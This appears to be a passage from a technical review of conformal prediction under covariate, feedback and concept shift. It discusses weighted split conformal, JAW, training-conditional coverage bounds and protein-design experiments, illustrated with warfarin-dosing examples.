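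The proof relies on work by Shah and Peters on how hard it is to test whether two variables are related once a third is known. Roughly speaking, continuous inputs can contain information in their far decimal places. The tenth decimal of a patient's exact body weight might reveal both her hospital and something about her dose. This is still covariate shift, because the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way at both hospitals. But in any finite sample it looks just like a change in how patients respond to the drug, and no method can guard against every such change unless its intervals include nearly all outcomes.

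The result does not apply to JAW because JAW assumes that the weights are known. Other methods either assume something about the ratio or have a guarantee that holds only in large samples.

### Guarding against a range of weights

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) starts from known weights with an upper limit $b$. The method uses rejection sampling, keeping each calibration point with probability $w(X_i)/b$. The kept points are independent draws from the test population, so an exact binomial bound applies to the errors among them. This gives a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the prediction sets miss no more than a chosen share of outcomes.

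Rejection sampling keeps, on average, only $1/b$ of the calibration points. In the overlap example that leaves 8 of 200, and even if the sets cover all eight outcomes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 31%. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted points, or about 725 calibration patients.

When the weights are unknown, Park and colleagues start from an interval around each weight and choose a threshold that works for every combination of weights within the intervals. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), which adapts the method to label shift, explains that this makes the prediction sets larger. To get the intervals, Park and colleagues assume that the two input distributions are smooth, which rules out large changes in density between nearly identical inputs. In tests on nine shifts in image data, their sets kept the error rate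 below the 10% limit, while ordinary weighted split sometimes exceeded it. This test was stricter than weighted split's guarantee, which covers only the average error rate.

A simpler version of this idea works for weighted split and JAW. The auditor computes the interval for every plausible set of weights and reports the smallest interval that contains them all. If the plausible sets include the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reported interval covers with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$ for weighted split and $1-2\alpha-\delta$ for JAW. This version doesn't need separate data for the weights, because the guarantee for the interval computed with the true weights doesn't depend on how the auditor found the plausible sets.

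If 50 of 100 new patients at the second hospital are over 70, a 95% confidence interval for the share of patients over 70 there runs from about 40% to 60%. If we know that this share is 20% at the first hospital, and only age differs between the hospitals, an older patient's weight is between 2.7 and 6 times a younger one's. In the earlier example with 19 calibration patients and $\alpha=0.2$, a ratio of 4 gave margins of 2.4 mg for younger patients and 3.0 mg for older ones. No ratio between 2.7 and 6 gives a larger margin for either group. Allowing for uncertainty about the weights therefore doesn't widen the intervals here, but it lowers the guaranteed coverage by 5 percentage points.

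This is easy because a single number describes the shift. With 17 continuous inputs, the auditor would need a believable range for a whole function, and that range would probably be so wide that the intervals would be of little use.

### Correcting the weights with a model of the errors

A second way to estimate coverage at the new hospital is to model how the errors depend on the inputs. Let $m_t(x)$ be the probability that the error is at most $t$ for a patient with input $x$. We can average an estimate $\hat m_t$ over the new patients, whose inputs we know, and then correct it with the weighted labelled data:

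$$\hat c(t) = \underset{\text{test inputs}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \hat m_t(X_j)\ +\ \underset{\text{labelled data}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \hat w(X_i)\big[\mathbf 1\{R_i \le t\}-\hat m_t(X_i)\big].$$

Here the $R_i$ are errors of a fixed model on held-out points, and $\hat w$ is scaled to average 1. If $\hat m_t$ is right, the term in brackets averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term removes the error in $\hat m_t$. In general the bias is

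$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))(m_t(X)-\hat m_t(X))\big],$$

which is a product of the two errors.

In the two-hospital example, suppose a margin $t$ covers 95% of younger and 70% of older patients, so coverage at the second hospital is 82.5%. Weights that imply 35% older patients give an estimate of 86.25%. A model with 75% coverage for older patients gives 85%. The combined estimate is 83.25%, which is closer to the true coverage than either separate estimate, even though the weights and the model are both wrong.

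Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed calibration of this kind in 2024. According to *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025), its coverage error in large samples is bounded by the product of two estimation errors, one in the ratio and one in the quantiles of the score. Qiu and colleagues also use a corrected estimate. Their method, PredSet-1Step, estimates the error rate at each candidate threshold, computes a confidence bound for that rate and picks a threshold whose bound is low enough. They tested it on HIV risk data from South Africa, with labelled data from urban and rural communities and a target population of peri-urban communities, and report that it reached its nominal coverage.

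The guarantee for PredSet-1Step holds only in the limit and may need a very large sample to become accurate. The error in its confidence level is typically of order $n^{1/4}$ times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. If both estimation errors shrink like $n^{-1/3}$, the error in the confidence level shrinks like $n^{-1/12}$, so halving it would take 4,096 times as much data. This is only a bound, and the method may do much better in practice, but it gives little assurance to an auditor with a few hundred records. She would also need labelled cases that the audited model was not trained on, because Qiu and colleagues treat the score function as fixed.

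### Avoiding the ratio

*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* never estimates the ratio for individual patients. It fits the threshold as a function $h(x)$ of the inputs by quantile regression, with a penalty that steers the fit towards correct coverage under the shift. The penalty involves the unknown ratio, but only through averages that the data can supply. For any function $h$, for instance,

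$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(X)\,h(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[h(X)],$$

and the right-hand side is just the average of $h$ over unlabelled test inputs.

An average over many patients is much easier to estimate than the ratio at every point of a 17-dimensional space, so the approach is attractive when there are many inputs. But the auditor has to choose a class of functions for $h$ and a penalty strength. The impossibility result also applies here, so without further assumptions the method can't guarantee exact coverage for every shift in a finite sample.

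### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can detect many of these problems without new outcomes by checking four numbers: the effective sample size, the largest normalised weight of any new patient, the share of infinite intervals, and the difference in make-up between the weighted training data and the new patients. The table gives these numbers for 200 training patients and $\alpha=0.1$. In every row, the group that matters makes up half of the second hospital's patients.

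| Situation | Effective size | Largest normalised weight | Infinite intervals | Group's weighted share in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group is 20% of training data, true weights | 128 | 1.2% | none | 50% |
| Same, but weights imply a 35% share | 175 | 0.9% | none | 35% |
| Group is 2% of training data, true weights | 16 | 11% | 50% | 50% |
| Same, weights capped at 10 | 43 | 6.7% | none | 29% |
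| Group is 2% of the population but absent from the sample, true weights | 200 | 20% | 50% | 0% |

The effective sample size is high in some of the worst cases. Underestimating or capping the weights raises it by making them more equal. When the sample contains nobody from the group, all 200 weights are the same and the effective size is 200, as if there were no shift. This happens in about 2% of samples from the example population. The auditor should therefore also check the new patients' weights, where the problem is immediately visible.

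The largest normalised weight also limits how far coverage can exceed $1-\alpha$. In weighted split with the true weights and no ties, the excess is at most the average of the largest weight among the $n+1$ points. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) includes a similar term, which is small when no single observation has much of the total weight.

Infinite intervals should be counted separately in the audit report, since averages and medians can hide them. If they all belong to one recognisable group, the auditor can leave that group out and audit the rest. Within the remaining population the weights change only by a constant factor, so the guarantee applies there, provided she defines the group by inputs and without looking at the residuals. In the third row of the table, this leaves 196 equally weighted training patients and no infinite intervals, but the excluded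 half of the hospital can't be audited until there is labelled data for it.

Of the four checks, only comparing weighted averages detects the wrong weights in the second and fourth rows. With many inputs, the auditor can compare the weighted mean of each one, but two populations may agree on every mean and still differ in how the inputs combine. She can look for such differences by training a second classifier, on records not used to fit the weights, to tell the weighted training inputs from the test inputs.

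If each population makes up half of the second classifier's data, its lowest possible error rate is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. This minimum is 50% for perfect weights and 42.5% for the weights that imply 35% instead of 50%. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with missing inputs, uses a classifier's error to estimate a lower bound on coverage from data. The bound gets weaker as the two samples become easier to separate after weighting. An error rate near 50% is evidence only that the weighted inputs match, and only if the classifier is good enough to find a difference.

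Balance is also hardest to check when overlap is poor. With an effective sample size of 16, the group's weighted share varies by about 12 percentage points by chance, so a share of 35% would not be clear evidence that the weights are wrong.

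## What average coverage does not promise

Average coverage can hide poor coverage in one group. If a hospital's 90% intervals cover only 45% of a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, but 95% of the others, overall coverage is still 90%. Averaging over training sets can also hide failures. A method that covered every patient for 90% of possible training sets and none for the other 10% would have 90% coverage.

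The theorems for weighted split and JAW guarantee coverage only on average over training sets and patients. That average is useful to a regulator who approves one audit procedure for many companies, each with its own data, because she needs to know what share of all the intervals will miss. A hospital has one training set and may use the resulting intervals for years, so it needs to know how often those particular intervals cover. A patient wants to know how often the intervals cover the outcomes of people like her.

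### The training set in hand

Write $D$ for the labelled data and

$$P_e(D) = P\{Y_{n+1} \notin \hat C(X_{n+1}) \mid D\}$$

for the miss rate of the intervals built from them. The average guarantees limit the expected value of $P_e(D)$, to $\alpha$ for weighted split and $2\alpha$ for JAW. For JAW with $\alpha = 0.1$, this still allows up to 40% of training sets to produce intervals that miss more than half of all patients.

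Split conformal prediction does much better when there is no shift. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, restate a result that Vovk proved in 2012. With $m$ calibration points and any fitting algorithm,

$$P\left\{P_e(D) > \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right\} \le \delta .$$

With 1,267 calibration patients, half of the Seoul training data, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the hospital can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most 13.4%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, it can run the method at $\alpha = 0.065$. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound in small samples. With 100 calibration patients, the hospital would use the 96th smallest error as its margin instead of the 91st.

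This works because the calibration errors are independent once the model is fixed, so their quantiles tend to be close to the true ones. Leave-one-out residuals aren't independent, because each patient helps train the models that produce everyone else's residuals. Bian and Barber prove that the jackknife+ has no comparable guarantee without further assumptions. For any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, they construct an algorithm for which such a guarantee fails.

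Suppose that all doses are below 10 mg and that the possible inputs fall into many equally likely classes, one for each hour on a clock face. To make a prediction, their algorithm moves the clock hand forward by the class number of each training patient, and then by that of the patient in question. If the hand stops in a marked arc covering slightly less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the face, the model predicts 0 mg. Otherwise it predicts 20 mg.

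When a leave-one-out model predicts the dose of the patient it left out, the hand moves by the class numbers of all $n$ training patients, so it stops in the same place whichever patient was left out. For nearly a fraction $\alpha$ of training sets, this place is in the arc, so all the leave-one-out predictions are 0 mg and all the residuals are below 10 mg.

For a new patient, the hand stops in a different place for each model, because each model leaves out a different training patient. In a large sample, enough of the models predict 20 mg to determine the lower endpoint. Subtracting a residual from 20 mg leaves more than 10 mg, so the whole interval lies above every possible dose. With most other training sets, the intervals cover nearly everyone, which keeps average coverage on target.

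Bian and Barber prove that the probability of such a failure is at least $\alpha - 6\sqrt{\log n/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this lower bound is positive only for $n$ above about 38,000. An intermediate step in their proof gives a tighter bound, which is 1.9% of training sets for 2,534 patients. At $n = 200$ both bounds are negative, so the theorem establishes nothing about samples of that size.

The problem extends beyond invented algorithms. Bian and Barber found highly variable coverage with ordinary linear regression when the number of training points was close to the number of input variables. In similar simulations, the jackknife+ had kept its *average* coverage at about 90%.

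CV+ has a guarantee of this kind because the errors within a fold are independent given that fold's model. With $K$ folds of $m$ points each, its miss rate is at most

$$2\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten folds of 253 patients, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, this is 40%. For ten folds of 20 patients it is 93%, which is almost no guarantee at all.

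### What stability adds

The clock algorithm is extremely unstable, because adding one training patient can change any prediction from 0 to 20 mg. Bian and Barber conjectured that stability would rule out such failures. Liang and Barber (2023) proved this conjecture for both the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*.

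They measure stability by $\beta_m$, the average change in a prediction when $m$ points are added to a training set of $n-1$. If the jackknife+ interval is widened by $\gamma$ on each side, then

$$P_e(D) < \alpha + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2\min(n,m)}} + 2\left(\frac{2\beta_m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3\delta - (2\beta_m/\gamma)^{1/3}$. The bound starts from $\alpha$, without the factor of 2.

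The proof uses $m$ hypothetical extra labelled patients as a test set for the intervals. A small test set measures coverage poorly, so $m$ must be large, which means the model must be stable when many patients are added to the training data. As $n$ grows without limit, stability against a single extra patient is enough, because $m$ can grow slowly enough that the combined effect of the small changes stays small. If the outcome has a bounded density given the inputs, the intervals don't need to be widened.

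These results make the jackknife+ more credible in large samples, but the bounds are too loose to be useful to a hospital. With 200 training patients and a perfectly stable model, the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence is still 40%. For five-nearest-neighbour regression on 2,534 patients, Liang and Barber's version of the bound for this kind of stability exceeds 100% for every choice of $m$.

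### Bounds for JAW under covariate shift

JAW with equal weights is the jackknife+, so the clock example applies to JAW too. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) derive bounds for JAW and for weighted split and full conformal prediction. They assume the true likelihood ratio is known and never exceeds a constant $B$.

For weighted split with $m$ calibration points and any fitting algorithm, the miss rate is at most

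$$\alpha + B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{m}} + 2C\sqrt{\frac{B}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem but whose value nobody has worked out. Doubling the largest weight doubles the middle term, and it then takes four times as much data to bring that term back down.

The bound for JAW uses all $n$ training points in place of the $m$ calibration points and has an extra term for stability, $L\,A_n$, with

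$$A_n = \frac{2\kappa_2 c_{n-1}}{\kappa_1}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\log\frac{2p}{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

It holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$. The terms come from three further assumptions:

- Removing any one point from any dataset of size $n$ changes no prediction by more than $c_n/2$. This is called *uniform stability*, and it is stricter than Liang and Barber's condition, which concerns only average changes.
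- The model has $p$ parameters, and the largest change in any prediction is between $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ times the largest change in any parameter.
- The density of the errors in the test population is at most $L$.

If $c_n$ shrinks like $1/n$, the stability term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound for weighted full conformal prediction has the same form, and its stability term has the same leading part.

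At $n = 200$, the JAW bound is uninformative. In the two-hospital example, where the largest weight is 2.5, the middle term is 0.52 at $\delta = 0.05$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the upper bound on the miss rate is therefore above 62%, before adding the terms for $C$ and for stability. In Prinster and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size was about a quarter of the original. This requires a largest weight of at least about 4, which raises the bound to at least 94%.

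The stability term is no better. Pournaderi and Xiang verify their assumptions only for ridge regression with bounded inputs and outcomes, where $c_n$ is inversely proportional to the penalty $\lambda$. With the penalty added to the average squared error, the term is about $220/\lambda$ for 17 inputs scaled to a total length of at most 1, doses within 5 mg of a central value, an error density of at most 0.5 per mg and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a penalty of 2,200, which forces all the model's predictions to within 0.01 mg of one another.

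In practice, coverage varies far less than these bounds allow. In JAW's experiments, the spread was a few percentage points. But Pournaderi and Xiang found, on four datasets with an 80% target, that coverage varied more between training sets with covariate shift and weighting than with neither.

For weighted split, Pournaderi has since removed the unknown constant. A threshold that is too low must lie below one fixed quantile of the test population's errors, so it is enough to control a single weighted average at that quantile instead of the whole distribution of errors at once. In the two-hospital example at $\alpha = 0.1$, the resulting 95% confidence bound on the miss rate is 35% with 100 calibration patients and 14% with 1,267.

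To certify the target itself, the hospital has to aim for higher coverage, because otherwise about half of all calibration sets fall short of the target. With a largest weight of 4, this bound needs at least 1,100 calibration points to give a finite interval when certifying 95% coverage at 95% confidence. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that sets one threshold for all patients, some error distribution makes coverage deviate from the target by an amount proportional to the square root of the average squared weight divided by $m$.

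JAW has had no such improvement. Of the four papers that Pournaderi compares on this subject, only the one written with Xiang deals with the jackknife+ and full conformal prediction. A hospital that needs a guarantee for its own training set should therefore keep some labelled patients out of training and use weighted split conformal prediction.

### Coverage for one patient

The group with 45% coverage makes up a tenth of the first hospital's patients. If the model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.64 mg in this group and 0.5 mg for everyone else, the first hospital's margin is 0.98 mg. At a second hospital, where the group makes up half of the patients, the same margin would cover 70% of patients overall.

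Correct weights raise the margin to 2.10 mg and bring average coverage back to 90%. But everyone still gets the same margin, which covers 80% of the group and nearly 100% of the others, whose intervals are now far wider than they need to be. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) confirms more generally that weights which restore average coverage don't by themselves make the miss rate small for particular inputs.

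Dividing each error by the standard deviation for that kind of patient would help more. The margins would then be 2.70 mg for the group and 0.82 mg for the others, and both would have 90% coverage at either hospital. The auditor would have to estimate those standard deviations, though, and with 17 clinical variables the estimates could be poor.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman showed this for continuous inputs, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from their result.

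Intervals with guaranteed 90% coverage at each patient's exact weight would have to include almost every dose. For example, suppose a patient weighs 71.3 kg, and in a hypothetical world otherwise identical to ours, everyone within a millionth of a gram of her weight needs 500 mg. The training data would almost certainly contain nobody that close to her, so they would look the same in both worlds. Her interval would have to include 500 mg at least 90% of the time in the hypothetical world, and therefore in ours as well. The same argument applies to any other dose.

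An auditor could relax the goal and ask for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. Running a method at 99% overall coverage achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. But 99% intervals are often too wide to be useful, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites Barber and colleagues on the inherent difficulty of even such relaxed goals.

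In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest treating the neighbourhood of one patient as the new population. Training patients similar to her get large weights, and the guarantee then applies on average to people drawn from that neighbourhood. JAW's theorem allows the same choice of weights. But the auditor must recompute the weights for each patient, and a narrow neighbourhood leaves a small effective sample size. With many inputs, hardly any training patients may be similar enough to get a large weight.

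### Groups and classes of shifts

JAW can guarantee coverage for groups named in advance, using leave-one-out residuals. Its theorem holds for any known covariate shift, including a shift to a population that contains only one group. The likelihood ratio is then constant inside the group and zero outside it. The auditor therefore picks the endpoints from the group's training patients, while each leave-one-out model still trains on all patients but one. Coverage within the group is at least $1-2\alpha$, averaged over training sets.

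At $\alpha = 0.1$, finite intervals require at least nine training patients from the group, and a group that makes up a tenth of patients will have 20 in a training set of 200, on average. If the auditor does this for each of several non-overlapping groups, the guarantee also holds at any hospital where only the mix of these groups differs, even if she doesn't know the new mix.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this idea from separate groups to a class of shifts. The auditor chooses a class of functions of the inputs, such as all linear combinations of age, weight and some group indicators. Each non-negative function $f$ in the class describes a possible new population, in which inputs with a large $f(x)$ are more common. The method guarantees coverage for all of these populations simultaneously, so the auditor doesn't have to know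 which one she will face.

To do this, the method replaces the single threshold with a function from the class. It fits this function by quantile regression to the calibration errors and a trial error for the new patient. Full conformal prediction uses trial outcomes in the same way, but here the method refits only the threshold and keeps the model fixed.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists three drawbacks of the stronger guarantee. The auditor has to know in advance what kinds of shift to expect, the threshold must be recomputed for every patient, and the prediction sets tend to be larger. The guarantee does not cover shifts outside the expected class. If the class includes shifts in age but not in kidney function, a hospital with more renal disease may fall outside it.

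*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives group guarantees that also hold for the specific calibration set used, and the groups may depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. Its error bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, reducing one term of the bound to 5 percentage points takes about 284,000 calibration points. If only one group matters, calibrating separately within it takes far less data. By Vovk's bound, about 600 calibration patients from the group are enough for 95% confidence that the group's miss rate is at most 5 percentage points above $\alpha$.

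Both methods calibrate on points the model was not trained on, so neither gives JAW a guarantee for the particular training set used. With leave-one-out residuals, a patient can get an average guarantee for a group she belongs to, if someone chooses the group before looking at the residuals. A regulator can ensure this by requiring companies to list the groups, and to report coverage for each, before the audit begins. The list has to be short, because a group with fewer than nine training patients gets only infinite intervals at $\alpha = 0.1$.

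## When the model shapes its test data or the outcome's relation to the inputs changes

JAW's theorem allows any test population that someone could have fixed before the training data existed. Protein design breaks this condition. An engineer measures the fitness of some protein sequences (how brightly they fluoresce, for example), trains a model on the measurements, and then tests new sequences that the model predicts will have high fitness. With different training data, she would have had a different model and tested different sequences.

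This dependence can greatly reduce coverage even if no kind of input becomes more common. Suppose ten sequences have the same true fitness, the engineer measures each once, and each measurement has a 10% chance of reading too high by a fixed amount. Her model predicts that a sequence's next measurement will equal its last one. If she repeats the measurement on a random sequence, the prediction is right 82% of the time. If she repeats it on the sequence with the highest reading, the prediction is right only 38% of the time, because that reading is probably too high. Yet each sequence is equally likely to have the highest reading, so averaged over training sets, the inputs have not shifted.

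### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation *feedback covariate shift*. The data arise in three steps:

1. The training points come independently from $P_X \times P_{Y|X}$.
2. The training data $D$ determine a new input distribution, $\tilde P_{X;D}$.
3. The test input comes from $\tilde P_{X;D}$, and its outcome comes from the same $P_{Y|X}$ as before.

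The rule in step 2 can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it doesn't depend on the order of the data. The definition therefore covers active learning, where a model is used to select the cases expected to improve it most. It would also cover a hospital that used a dosing model only for patients with a predicted dose below 5 mg.

The likelihood ratio $w(x;D)$, which is how much more common $x$ is under $\tilde P_{X;D}$ than under $P_X$, now depends on the training data $D$ as well as the input $x$. The tournament argument in the JAW proof still works, because the strange points have at most $2\alpha$ of the total weight whatever the weights are, and a miss still means that the new point is strange. However, the step that turns weights into probabilities fails.

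That step computes the probability that each of the shuffled files is the new one. If file $j$ is new, the other $n$ files were the training data, and the engineer's rule used them to choose file $j$. The probability that file $j$ is new is therefore proportional to $w(x_j; \text{the other } n \text{ files})$, which involves a different design distribution for each $j$. When file $j$ is actually a training point, the other files include the new sequence and its fitness, which nobody has measured yet.

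Fannjiang and colleagues avoid this problem by using full conformal prediction, which already tries every candidate outcome. They compute the weights for each candidate as if it were the true outcome, and the resulting set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But computing the weights and errors requires fitting $n+1$ models for each candidate outcome of each test point. With 192 training sequences, 200 test sequences and a grid of 100 candidates, that makes 3.86 million models. For linear models, algebraic shortcuts reduce the number to 38,600.

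Weighted split conformal prediction needs only one model, and it keeps its guarantee as long as the engineer designs sequences without using the calibration data. The design distribution is then fixed with respect to the calibration points, so the shift is an ordinary covariate shift.

### Weights from models that leave a point out

In *JAWS-X*, Prinster and colleagues adapt JAW to feedback covariate shift and call the result JAW-FCS. It computes the interval from the same leave-one-out predictions and residuals as JAW, with new weights. Let $Z_{-j}$ be the training data without point $j$, and $Z_{1:n}$ the full training data. The normalised weights are proportional to

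$$w(x;Z_{-j})\,w(X_j;Z_{-j}) \ \text{ for training point } j, \qquad w(x;Z_{1:n})^2 \ \text{ for the new point } x .$$

The two factors for point $j$ describe what the engineer would have done if she had applied her rule to the data without $j$. One is the relative chance that she would have chosen the new sequence, and the other is the relative chance that she would have chosen sequence $j$. None of the factors depends on the unknown outcome, so $n$ leave-one-out models are enough for any number of test points. If the ratio doesn't depend on the training data, $w(x)$ appears in every term and cancels, which leaves JAW's ordinary weights.

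JAW-FCS requires more knowledge of the ratio than JAW, where an unknown constant factor cancels. In JAW-FCS, each leave-one-out dataset has its own design distribution with its own constant, so the constants don't cancel. A protein engineer can often calculate them because she chose both the training distribution and the design rule.

Prinster and colleagues state that JAW-FCS covers with probability at least $1-2\alpha$ under any feedback covariate shift, as long as every possible design distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to $P_X$. This claim is too general, because these assumptions don't connect the rule for $n$ training points, which produces the actual test sequence, with the rule for $n-1$ points, which supplies the training weights.

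An artificial rule for choosing test sequences shows the problem. Suppose 10% of sequences have fitness 1, the others have fitness 0, and the model always predicts 0. The rule chooses only sequences with fitness 1 when the number of training points is even, and chooses at random when it is odd. With 2,000 training sequences, each leave-one-out set has 1,999, so the rule would choose at random for every such set. Each training sequence therefore has weight 1, and the new one has weight $10^2 = 100$. The roughly 1,800 training sequences with fitness 0 have residuals of zero and 86% of the total weight. At $\alpha = 0.2$, they determine both endpoints, so the interval is the single value 0. It practically always misses the new sequence's fitness of 1, although coverage should be 60% under the theorem.

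Realistic design rules change little when the engineer adds one data point, so the conditioning argument gives only a slightly weaker guarantee for them. If the total variation distance between the JAW-FCS weights and the correct weights is never more than $\delta$, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha-2\delta$. A common design rule picks sequence $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\,\hat\mu(x))$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift. If one extra training point never changes a prediction by more than $\varepsilon$, then $2\delta$ is at most $4\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, for example, the guarantee falls by at most 6 percentage points.

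### Protein design and active learning

Prinster and colleagues tested JAW-FCS with this exponential rule on protein sequences whose red and blue fluorescence other researchers had already measured. Each colour gave a dataset covering every sequence under study, so the team could look up the true outcome of any designed sequence. They added artificial measurement noise and used the exact weights. In each of 20 repetitions, they trained neural networks and random forests on 192 sequences and tested them on 200 designed ones.

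They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 3. At $\lambda = 3$, a sequence with a predicted fitness one unit higher is 20 times as likely to be chosen. JAW-FCS and weighted split conformal prediction kept coverage at the 90% target for every value of $\lambda$, on both datasets and with both kinds of model. The unweighted jackknife+ and ordinary split conformal prediction lost coverage.

The JAW-FCS intervals were generally narrower than the weighted split intervals, and the designed sequences had higher predicted fitness, because the models were trained on all 192 sequences. Predicted fitness is a weak measure of success, though, since a design rule favours sequences whose fitness the model overestimates.

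A second experiment used active learning on the airfoil data, with weights estimated from the data. Each of eight rounds added 16 points to the training data, favouring those with uncertain predictions under a Gaussian process, a model that estimates its own uncertainty. Over 30 repetitions, JAW-FCS kept coverage above 90%, with smaller errors and generally narrower intervals than weighted split. In the early rounds, weighted split had so few calibration points that its median interval was sometimes infinite. JAW-KLOO and weighted CV+, which need fewer refits, also kept their coverage in both experiments.

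The active-learning results also fall outside the theorem's assumptions because, after the first round, the training data include points that a model chose, so they are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

### Several rounds of feedback

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends full and split conformal prediction to repeated rounds. After $n$ independent initial points, the distribution of each new input may depend on all the earlier data, but $P_{Y|X}$ stays the same. The joint density of $m$ points is then

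$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(x_j \mid z_1,\dots,z_{j-1}) \ \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x_j).$$

The second product is the same in every order, so it cancels when we compute the probability that a given file is the latest one. The first product contains only the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its inputs, and whoever runs the algorithm can calculate these without knowing how fitness depends on the sequence.

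The computation still grows quickly because a sequence chosen in round 5 might also have been chosen in round 2, which would have changed all the later choices. With 32 initial points, the fifth round involves $33 \times 34 \times 35 \times 36 \times 37$ combinations, or about 52 million. The paper's practical method keeps only the factors from the last few rounds, an approximation that the exact guarantee doesn't cover. With two rounds, about 1,300 combinations remain.

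In simulated protein design with ridge regression and 32 initial points, the two-round approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds and on both fluorescence datasets. Unweighted full conformal prediction and the single-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues did not. With neural networks and split conformal prediction, approximations using three or four rounds kept coverage over ten rounds, but some intervals were infinite. In active learning, the three-round approximation kept coverage for 70 rounds.

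Infinite intervals indicate that the algorithm has moved too far from its data. In further experiments, limiting how strongly the algorithm could favour particular inputs made the intervals finite without losing coverage. An engineer can therefore accept a less aggressive design rule to get useful intervals, but a hospital can't choose its patients this way.

### Why "any distribution" still means a known one

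The same paper's theorem for arbitrary joint densities needs the density to calculate its weights, and the data can't always supply it.

Suppose a laboratory has 200 records from a working instrument. If the instrument keeps working, the new record is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 errors. If it breaks just before the next measurement, the new record might always have the largest error. The correct weight for the record with the largest error is $1/201$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The 200 records have the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which weights to use.

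The auditor therefore has to supply at least the parts of the density that don't cancel. Under feedback covariate shift, those parts come from a known algorithm. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, $p(y|x)$ no longer cancels, and she would have to know how it changed.

### A change that inputs cannot reveal

Such a change is often called *concept shift*. Suppose warfarin doses at the first hospital are normally distributed around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 1 mg. A margin of 1.645 mg then covers 90% of patients. Patients at the second hospital have the same mix of recorded inputs, but more of them carry a gene variant that nobody recorded. For simplicity, suppose this makes every patient's dose 1 mg lower than that of a patient with the same inputs at the first hospital.

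The true likelihood ratio is 1 for everyone, so weighting changes nothing. The same margin covers only 74% of patients at the second hospital. Yet every check from the section on weights gives a perfect result. The effective sample size is at its maximum, no interval is infinite, and no classifier can distinguish the two sets of inputs better than by guessing.

More unlabelled patients would not help, because their inputs have the same distribution whether the doses have changed or not.

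### Fixed weights and a coverage gap

With some labelled data from after the change, an auditor can give those records more weight by using the weighted jackknife+ from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. She gives each training point a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, for instance according to its age. The new point has weight 1. After dividing by the total to get normalised weights $p_i$, she computes the interval in the same way as for JAW. Its coverage is at least

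$$1-2\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and their distribution after swapping point $i$ with the new point. The sum is the coverage gap. It is zero for exchangeable data, because swapping then changes nothing.

The tournament argument explains the formula. Suppose we choose a point at random with probabilities $p_i$ and swap it with the new point. The strange points have at most $2\alpha$ of the weight, so the chosen point is strange with probability at most $2\alpha$. Undoing the swap raises this probability by at most $d_i$ when the chosen point is $i$, and so by at most $\sum_i p_i d_i$ on average. The new point must have the largest weight so that any point that is strange after the swap was also strange before it.

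For example, suppose a hospital changed its target clotting level some time ago, which lowered all doses by 1 mg, with the same standard deviation of 1 mg as before. It has 200 records from before the change and 50 from after it. For an older record, $d_i$ is 0.52. For a newer one it is zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the choice of weight for the older records has these effects:

| Weight of older records | Coverage gap | Guaranteed coverage | Effective sample size |
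|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 points | 39% | 250 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 65% | 94 |
| 0 | none | 80% | 50 |

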